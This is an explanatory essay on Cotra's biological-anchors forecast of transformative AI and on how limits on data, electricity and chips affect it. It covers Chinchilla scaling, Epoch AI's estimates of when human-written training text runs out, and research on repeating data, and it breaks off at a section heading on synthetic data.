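# Data, power and chip supply as limits on the compute-based AI forecasts of 2020–2021

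## What the compute-based forecasts of 2020 and 2021 assumed

Compute-based forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when enough computing power to produce an AI of a given ability will become affordable, and use that date as a guide to when the AI will arrive. The fullest version of the method is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report that most readers call Bio Anchors. Ajeya Cotra was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra measured this as economic growth ten times faster than today's, which would double the economy in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five.

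Bio Anchors became the reference point for arguments about when such AI might arrive. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it "the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s", though he no longer finds its central date in the 2050s plausible. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised it for lay readers and used it in a larger argument about the importance of this century.

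Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and then when somebody could pay for it. But training also requires data, electricity and chips, which may be in short supply even for a buyer with enough money. A shortage might delay transformative AI by a few years, or it might limit computing power for decades, which would be a much bigger problem for the forecast. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what Cotra had already allowed for.

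### Training, tokens and FLOP

The AI systems in these forecasts are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. During training, a language model predicts the next token in a passage of text. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimates would take a person about 3,000 years to read.

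Researchers measure the work of training a model in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A simple network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it reads. Working out the corrections to the parameters takes roughly four more operations, so training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute, the total for the whole training run, was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (a three followed by 23 zeros). Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

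Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A single use takes far less computation than training the model did. Inference still matters to a forecast of training computation because a model has to run on every example it learns from, so a model that takes a lot of computation to run also takes a lot to train.

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a laboratory buys ten times as many FLOP as before and its new methods need only a quarter as many to reach the same ability, its effective compute grows fortyfold.

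### A requirement and a budget

Bio Anchors estimates a probability distribution over the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. For each year from 2025 to 2100, it then projects the largest amount of compute that an AI project could afford and how far algorithmic progress will have lowered the requirement. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the share of the distribution, adjusted for algorithmic progress, that falls within the compute a project could afford that year.

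Cotra used "transformative model" to mean a single trained model that would bring about the change in growth if people deployed many copies of it. She did not insist that transformative AI would take this form. In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, she said the single model was a proxy concrete enough to forecast a date for. Many specialised systems might together have the same effect sooner.

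The idea of using the brain as a yardstick was much older. Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others had compared the brain's processing power with the falling price of computers, and that they tended to forecast human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the largest cost, which is training, because a computer able to run a brain-like program is of little use until somebody searches for that program and finds it.

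### Six guesses from biology

Nobody knew in 2020 how much computation the search would take, so Cotra made six separate guesses, each anchored to a quantity in biology. Most of them depend on her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and if one firing is worth one to ten FLOP, the whole brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra supposed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of human-speed thinking, because human devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compared cameras with eyes, for example).

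The lifetime anchor is the lowest guess. It assumes that training a model takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra then multiplied this by 1,000 because AI models needed far more examples than people do, and because human artefacts generally take far more resources to make than natural ones.

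The evolution anchor, at the other end of the range, is the total computation of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra acknowledged that her estimate of it was crude. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as powerful as a nematode worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

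Three neural network anchors lie between these and carry most of the weight. They start from a model of the size just described and use the data needs of existing networks to extrapolate how much computation its training would take. They differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. The last anchor, the genome anchor, keeps the brain's computing power but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, on the reasoning that evolution searched over compact genomes, not directly over brains.

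Cotra trimmed the low end of each distribution before combining them. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP without transforming anything, so she set the probability of needing less than that to zero, and she discounted amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP by degrees. If so little computation were enough, some company would probably have tried it. The trimming moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. These are the results for 2020 methods:

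| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
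| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The estimates vary widely around their medians. Within each network anchor, horizon length alone varies by three orders of magnitude, and Cotra told Filan that the whole distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

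The last row of the table gives the probability she assigned to all six guesses being too low. She kept it at 10% because neural networks had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used to produce the same skills. She could see an argument for 25%, but not for 50%. When calculating dates, she lowered the figure gradually to 3% by 2100 to allow for breakthroughs.

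The weights are the most subjective part of the forecast and drew most of the criticism. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor's compute would be enough, while others doubted that anything less than the evolution anchor's would be. Cotra told Filan that weighting all six anchors equally hardly changed the probability thirty years out but made a real difference to the next five or ten. Cotra's text gives the short horizon a weight of 20% and the long horizon 15%, but a 2022 explainer by the research group Epoch AI reverses these figures.

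### The formula

For the three network anchors and the genome anchor, the training compute is

**F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs in one subjective second, which is the time it needs to process as much information as a person does in one real second. Cotra's central value is 10¹⁶ FLOP.

H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. It can be about a second for a language model, which gets feedback immediately after predicting the next word. A StarCraft player may need ten minutes to find out whether a game went well. For an animal under natural selection, the feedback is whether it reproduces, which takes years.

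K × P^α is the number of data points, or stretches of experience of this kind, that the model needs, where P is its number of parameters. Existing networks typically performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass over an input, and Cotra expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, which puts P near 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how data needs grow with model size. She took them from theory and from measurements on existing models, with central values of 1,700 and 0.8. An α of 0.8 means a model ten times larger needs about six times as many data points.

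Cotra's own worked case is a small one: a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour (H = 3,600) and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹. Raising P to the power 0.8 gives about 3.8 × 10⁷, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁰ data points. Then

3,600 × 10¹¹ × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

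(The printed formula has 10¹¹ where P should be, but her answer follows from 3 × 10⁹.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price she thought optimistic for 2020, the run would cost $200 million. She considered that enough to explain why nobody had done it.

Every term is larger for the transformative model. With P at 3 × 10¹⁴, the data term becomes 6.5 × 10¹⁴. If the horizon is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, which is the middle of the medium-horizon range, the product is 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median for that anchor is about seven times lower because she drew the terms from wide probability distributions instead of multiplying central values. That difference is small compared with the forecast's 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

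Most of that uncertainty comes from horizon length. Cotra thought that to automate research or a large share of jobs, a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She suspected that evolution had tuned this ability in humans over many generations, each a single trial lasting months or years, and training might likewise need many trials of that length. Shorter trials might be enough if a model could imitate experts, learn from human ratings of its intermediate steps, learn short pieces of reasoning and string them together, or carry short-horizon skills over to long tasks by itself.

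One of her toy calculations shows how much this last possibility can change the effective horizon. It assumes that a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if the share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

### Three trends that close the gap

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), estimated that the kind of training run Cotra described would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021, many times the world's wealth. Three trends were expected to lower the cost and raise the budget until such a run became affordable.

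Cotra's forecast assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at about $1 billion in 2025 and double every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Cotra told Filan that this would happen around 2050, when one run would cost something like a trillion dollars. Some readers had found that sum absurd, while others had said transformative AI would be worth far more.

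Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, with the total fall capped at about six orders of magnitude, half of the twelve she counted over the previous 75 years. She guessed the cap, reasoning that hardware progress was probably slowing but that new technologies, such as optical computing, might keep it going.

She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. This was the input she trusted least. She also set a separate limit on total improvement for each anchor, and told Filan that she had set those limits "with very little to go on, basically nothing to go on".

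As a rough calculation, if a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and the price halves every two and a half years, a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and a $1 billion run comes to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 75 million times as much, or about 26 doublings. If spending, price and algorithms each contribute one doubling every two and a half years, effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year and the gap closes in 22 years, around 2047. The full model's median was 2053, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

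The same calculation works for the evolution anchor in 2100. By then the richest economy, growing at 3% a year, can fund a training run of about $2 trillion. At the hardware cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, that buys 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic progress has by then lowered the anchor's median from 10⁴¹ to about 10³⁶ FLOP. The run only just reaches the median, and would fall short if spending, hardware or algorithmic progress had stopped an order of magnitude earlier.

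During the interview with Filan Cotra changed some of these inputs in her spreadsheet and read out what happened. With spending doubling every year, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%. With no algorithmic progress at all it fell to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell to 60%. The caps had little effect before the median, because none of them bites until after 2060. What counts for the first decades is how fast the trends run. (Several have since run at quite different speeds from the ones she chose.)

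### The results and their use

Karnofsky summarized Cotra's forecast as a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Epoch AI read values of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 from the same forecast. Cotra's more conservative settings moved the median to 2090, and her more aggressive settings moved it to 2040.

Open Philanthropy wanted these numbers to help it decide what to fund. Cotra told Filan that what mattered most was whether the probability of transformative AI within ten to twenty years was in the tens of percent. If it was, the organisation should put more money into AI risk and could make specific bets about which companies and methods would matter. If not, slower work would look better, such as educating people whose children might become AI researchers.

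Karnofsky wanted the numbers to support his argument that this could be the most important century in human history. His summary is part of a series of essays arguing that AI able to automate scientific and technological research might be developed this century and take the world into a "qualitatively different future". In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he called the method the biggest input into his thinking on timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement. An error of twenty years matters little to an argument about a whole century, and he titled a follow-up essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

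So Karnofsky relied heavily on the high end of the range of compute estimates. He expected the world to go, over the century, from having too little compute to run a human-sized model to having as much as even quite conservative estimates require. He considered the evolution anchor very conservative, and even that gave about a 50% chance by 2100. Bio Anchors was thus used both for a forecast for 2036 and for a claim about the century, and these are exposed to different risks. A five-year electricity shortage could make the 2036 forecast wrong without affecting the claim about the century. A permanent limit on computing power somewhere below 10³⁶ FLOP would undermine the claim about the century but not the 2036 forecast, which doesn't require that much.

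### Where electricity, chips and data came in

The affordability half of the model has inputs for the price of compute, spending, GDP growth, algorithmic progress and the weights on the anchors. It has no inputs for electricity, chip factory output or data centre construction time. These could affect the forecast only through the price of a FLOP, which includes what a buyer pays for power and hardware.

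That is a weak safeguard, because the price of computation in the model follows a path fixed in advance, regardless of demand. A project that spends five hundred times more in a given year gets five hundred times the computation. This was reasonable for the training runs of 2020, but it is a strong assumption for a run that costs 1% of the largest economy on Earth. The cap on hardware does not help either, since it limits only how much computation a dollar can buy, not how many chips the world can make.

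Cotra discussed limits on spending in financial terms. Epoch AI notes that she justified the figure of 1% of GDP by comparison with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She told Filan that to improve that part of the model, she would look at how much of the profit a firm could keep, where it could borrow and how much risk its backers would bear. Filan himself raised a physical difficulty: a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine that performs 10²⁰ per second would last about 10⁵ days, or more than 250 years. Cotra answered that training can often process many examples in parallel. She expected this to solve the problem for the anchors that need less compute, but was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons.

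According to Epoch AI, Cotra also argued that the model overstates the near-term chance of transformative AI, because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and understates the long-term chance, because researchers will have found other routes by then. She did not turn either correction into a number of years for limits on power or chips.

Data got more attention. The formula includes the number of data points a model needs, and a larger number makes training more expensive, but it has no term for how many data points exist. Cotra acknowledged this. She was 90% confident that at least one anchor would prove sufficient "given access to the requisite data and environments". An environment is the setting, real or simulated, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. When she listed jobs that short-horizon models could do, she added that training some of these models might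 not yet be feasible economically or logistically.

For long horizons, she pictured populations of AI agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, which would supply experience without any human writing it down. Somebody would still have to build the worlds, but she expected the worlds to need much less computation than the agents inside them. The last part of the report discusses whether data or environments would become a bottleneck, which critics soon disputed.

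In the interview, Cotra told Filan that transformative AI might arrive later than the forecasting model implied because "there might be bottlenecks in terms of data and environments". Even if people could afford the computation and knew how to train the AI, she said, they might still lack these other ingredients. She thought errors of this kind were considerable but smaller than the uncertainty already in the forecasting model.

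Karnofsky likewise listed "computing power is the bottleneck" among the assumptions that could make the forecast too early. He noted that giving an AI a huge number of tries at a task such as scientific research might be prohibitively difficult. He replied that if something other than compute became the limit, people would have powerful incentives to remove that limit and several decades to do it. This answer is fair for the claim about the century, but it is much weaker for the 10% probability he gave to the years before 2036.

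Cotra's formula, with her central values, implies that a transformative model needs 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each is one second of reading, the shortest horizon she considered, at about three tokens per second, the model must train on about 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, around 6,500 times as many as GPT-3 did. In the middle of the medium-horizon range, it needs about 660 billion years of experience at human speed, compared with 400,000 years for AlphaStar.

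## How much human-written text there is and how fast training uses it

In 2020 few people in machine learning would have objected to a forecast that ignored the supply of data, because the best experiments at the time suggested that a bigger compute budget should go mostly toward a bigger model, with only slightly more text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that this was wrong, and forecasters began to ask when training would use up the supply of human writing.

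### Why more compute calls for more text

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a run's compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a laboratory that trains a larger model must use less text. In 2020 laboratories usually followed a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had derived from experiments at OpenAI. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Most of the large models that followed trained on about 300 billion tokens, even though their sizes differed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion.

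Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the rule by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token (lower is better), and fitted the results with

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that no model could remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so a laboratory that enlarges its models without finding more text will eventually see little improvement, because the third term remains. The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, so N and D should both grow with the square root of compute, and the best ratio between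 them hardly changes as budgets grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation. Two other methods, which did not depend on this formula, gave almost the same split. The ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

Under the new rule, ten times the compute therefore requires about 3.2 times as much text, instead of 1.8 times under the old rule. With 10,000 times the compute, the new rule requires 100 times as much text, instead of about ten times.

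Hoffmann's team attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much the algorithm adjusts the model at each step and normally falls during a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length and judged short runs by the loss partway through the schedule, before the rate had come down. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, after which the rule is named, scored 67.6% on a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. They acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication study,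 others have since confirmed that data and model size should grow at about the same rate, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the data is better. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as a calibration from real training runs, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, rather than a fixed constant.

Cotra's assumption fell between Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule. A model ten times larger is trained on a little over twice as much data under Kaplan's rule, about six times as much under Cotra's exponent of 0.8, and ten times as much under the Chinchilla rule. So Bio Anchors was more pessimistic about data than most of the field in 2020, but it still underestimated how much data larger models would need.

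### The largest run the web could supply

In its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after the removal of duplicates. (The study's summary gives 500 trillion words, but its data section gives tokens.) At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 25 trillion parameters, and the run would take 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The same rule gives the text that a balanced run of any other size would need:

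| Compute budget | FLOP | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 50 billion | 1 trillion |
| Gopher and Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| The whole indexed web, read once | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 25 trillion | 500 trillion |
| Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though newer models whose developers publish no figures may exceed it. The limit of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 150 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would reach the limit in a little over three years, around 2028.

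The last row shows the training run that Epoch AI thought power and chip supplies would allow by 2030. It would need about 60% more text than the web held in 2024. The study projected that the web would grow by 50% by then, which would nearly close the gap if every page were usable, but most are not.

The web is also growing too slowly to meet the demand for training text in the long term. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) compares the growth of web text, about 3% a year, with a fourfold yearly increase in the compute that developers use to train on it. Compute growing at that rate needs twice as much text every year, but text growing at 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double.

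### How the exhaustion date moved from 2024 to 2028

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, made the first detailed forecast of when AI training would run out of human-written text. They revised it in 2024. The forecast required an estimate of how much text there was and a projection of how much of it training would use.

"Will we run out of data?" estimates the stock of text of any quality using five separate models, based on quantities such as the number of internet users, the size of the indexed web and the amount of speech people produce. The combined estimate runs from 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. The paper interprets this range in terms of who could collect the text. A single rich company such as Google could probably collect 100 trillion words, and all the technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching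 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, calls and video meetings.

High-quality text, a much smaller category, meant writing that had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors or votes from readers. The team estimated how much text existed in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. Such sources made up 30% to 50% of the best training datasets, so the team scaled its estimate up to 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

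Epoch AI projected the demand for training text in two ways. One projection continued the historical growth of datasets, which had been doubling about every 16 months. The other estimated dataset sizes from projected compute budgets using the Chinchilla rule. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, training would use up the stock of high-quality text in 2024 under both projections, with 90% intervals from 2023 to 2025. Text of any quality would last until 2032 under the first projection and 2040 under the second.

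The 2024 version gave the two kinds of projection equal weight and moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance of the date falling between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's accompanying summary, *Will we run out of data?*, gives two reasons for the change. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models at least as well as books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Experiments had also shown that models can be trained on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

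The new estimate of this effective stock was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The interval is roughly what results if 10% to 40% of the web's 500 trillion tokens are good enough to train on and repetition makes each one worth two to five tokens.

Later training runs supported the revision. At 0.8 words per token, the 2022 estimate of high-quality text is about 11 trillion tokens, or 21 trillion at the top of its range. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Developers exceeded the estimate by filtering more of the web. The forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024 was wrong because it underestimated the stock.

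### Small models that read a lot

The 2028 date assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, and many do not. The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it does not count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer with many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining. Reaching the same ability this way takes more compute for training but less for running the model.

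Overtraining uses up text much faster. At 100 training tokens per parameter, the web's 500 trillion tokens support a run of only 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a fifth of what they support at 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold overtraining would bring exhaustion forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about ten times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio.

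A more recent case is the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token, and it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with that much compute would use less than 6 trillion tokens. The comparison is loose, because Hoffmann's team derived the rule from models that use all their parameters for every token. Still, a run the size of Grok 4's with the same ratio of tokens to active parameters would require about 240 trillion tokens, most of the effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues observed that models nearest the compute frontier tend to be less overtrained, since the extra training takes the most compute there.

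Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the recent growth of training datasets at 2.7-fold a year, but published sizes have not kept up. Epoch AI's table of language models gives 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, both from April 2025, and between 14 and 23 trillion for several others from later that year. The table also lists 150 trillion for one of OpenAI's open models, which looks like an estimate and not a disclosure. At 2.7-fold a year, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would have become nearly 100 trillion by April 2026, three times what DeepSeek used. But OpenAI and Google did not publish dataset sizes even for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the largest datasets may well be undisclosed. Scarcity is also not the only possible explanation for the slowdown, because developers now spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns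 from a score instead of training on more web text.

### Filters, copyright and blocked crawlers

Most of the web is advertising, boilerplate or other low-quality text, and developers discard most of what they collect from it. Epoch AI reports that about 85% of the tokens collected for FineWeb, an open dataset, were discarded. The share discarded is partly a choice, because a developer who runs short of data can lower the quality threshold.

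The 500-trillion figure already excludes duplicates, but those that deduplication misses do some harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that concentrating a fixed amount of repetition on fewer passages made the model worse. A press release copied to a thousand sites is an example of this concentrated repetition.

Epoch AI thought in 2024 that copyright would not remove a large part of the stock, because most web text belongs to individuals who would struggle to prove that a model had trained on their work, while the large publishers could sell licences. OpenAI had already made deals with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media. Any losses would fall mainly on books and reputable news, so copyright threatens the quality of the data more than its quantity.

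This argument does not cover website owners who block the programs that collect pages, which any owner can do without a lawsuit. Blocking does not remove copies that developers or public archives already hold, so it should mostly slow the growth of the stock of text. That slowdown matters for news and other writing that has to be recent to be useful.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest way to make the stock of text last longer is to repeat it. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models on their data only once, and some researchers advised against repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure how much repeated tokens help. In one set of runs, they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied how many tokens were new. A model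 with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

They summarised the decline in value with a formula for effective data:

**D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))**

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first reading, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. With this value, reading the data four times is worth as much as reading 3.7 times as many unique tokens once, and reading it sixteen times is worth about 10.5 times as many. The total never exceeds 16 times, however often the data is repeated.

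The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that extra readings never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff's team saw this in their own runs, including some with 44 readings, but left it out of the formula. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting, and its revised law predicts a threshold beyond which more repetition is counterproductive.

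Chai and Xiong measured the decline more directly by comparing each run on repeated data with runs of the same model on fresh data. Reading a token a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as reading a new one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a new one after about four or five readings at the Chinchilla ratio, and after about ten when the model read 300 tokens per parameter. They also found that with a fixed amount of unique text, additional compute eventually makes the model worse, whether it goes into more parameters or more readings.

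Suppose that 100 trillion tokens of the web are good enough to train on. Chai and Xiong's fitted formula implies that repeating them at the Chinchilla ratio stays worthwhile for about five and a half passes, or 550 trillion tokens in total. Training on that many tokens would take roughly 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about as much as a single pass over the entire web. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, because their largest model had 361 million parameters and this run would train one with more than 27 trillion.

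Better training methods may also move the limit. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, the models overfitted. The researchers then raised the weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value, and larger models again performed better than smaller ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination. If that factor held at the scale of the web, it would matter more than any available new source of text. Their projections suggest that the gain persists with more data, but 200 million tokens is less than a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4 was trained on.

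A developer can also keep the amount of text fixed and make the model larger. In Hoffmann's formula, this reduces the part of the loss due to limited model size but not the part due to limited data. Epoch AI estimated that the gain would level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute with model size and data scaled together. That gain is substantial but expensive, because each improvement requires a much larger model, which also costs more to run.

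### Images, sound and private messages

The internet also holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI's 2024 study counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, which adds roughly 400 trillion tokens. Public audio adds another 50 to 100 trillion. Together these about double the stock of text. The compute a balanced training run can use grows with the square of its data, so the largest possible run quadruples. The study's estimate was somewhat higher, with such data possibly tripling the supply and allowing runs ten times larger.

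The rate for converting images and video into text tokens is doubtful. Some models of the time encoded an image as 1,024 tokens. At that rate, pictures would amount to many times more tokens than all the text on the web, though encoding them this way adds no information. The value of video as training data depends on how much a model learns from it about language, reasoning or science. Some experiments have found that training on speech and text together improves results, but Epoch AI noted that research on such transfer was scarce. In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues judged the stocks of images and video too small to prevent a bottleneck.

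In its study, Epoch AI allowed for these uncertainties and estimated that between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. For the top of the range, it took high estimates for text and images, assumed that both stocks would double, kept a fifth of the result and assumed the model would train on it ten times. It counted all ten passes as equal to new data, which neither Muennighoff's formula nor the later experiments support. The lower part of the range is more plausible, and it includes the 820 trillion tokens needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

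Private text is the other large reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms together hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. Adding both to a high estimate for the indexed web would triple the stock but postpone exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. They doubted that developers would get even this much, because training on private messages would seriously breach privacy, much of the writing is poor, and competing companies own it. Paying people to write is no better an option, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

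### Running out of good text

The indexed web's 500 trillion tokens include very different kinds of text, and some of the most useful are already scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as examples. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, filtering a standard web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A model for one of these languages would have run out of text in 2020.

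Substitutes help in some of these cases. Muennighoff's team found that adding computer code to the training data helped as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language. Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, using repetition and averaging, and got better results than from a single ordinary pass through all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. Good text seems to improve a model more than its token count suggests, which fits the finding that better data lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

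A general shortage of text would limit the size of training runs, probably to around 10²⁹ FLOP, unless developers find a replacement. A shortage of good text in medicine or research mathematics could hold back a model's ability in that field however large the training run, and general web pages would not make up for it. *AI in 2030* predicts that such specialist data will become steadily more valuable. It also concludes that human-written text might run out by 2030 but that data as a whole will not, largely because models can write training data.

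## Training on text written by AI models

Synthetic data, meaning training data produced by AI models instead of people, could end a shortage of tokens at once, because language models can write as much text as anyone will pay for. But a new model gains from synthetic text only if the text contains something the human-written originals did not, or presents their content in a form that is easier to learn from.

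### Four ways of making training text

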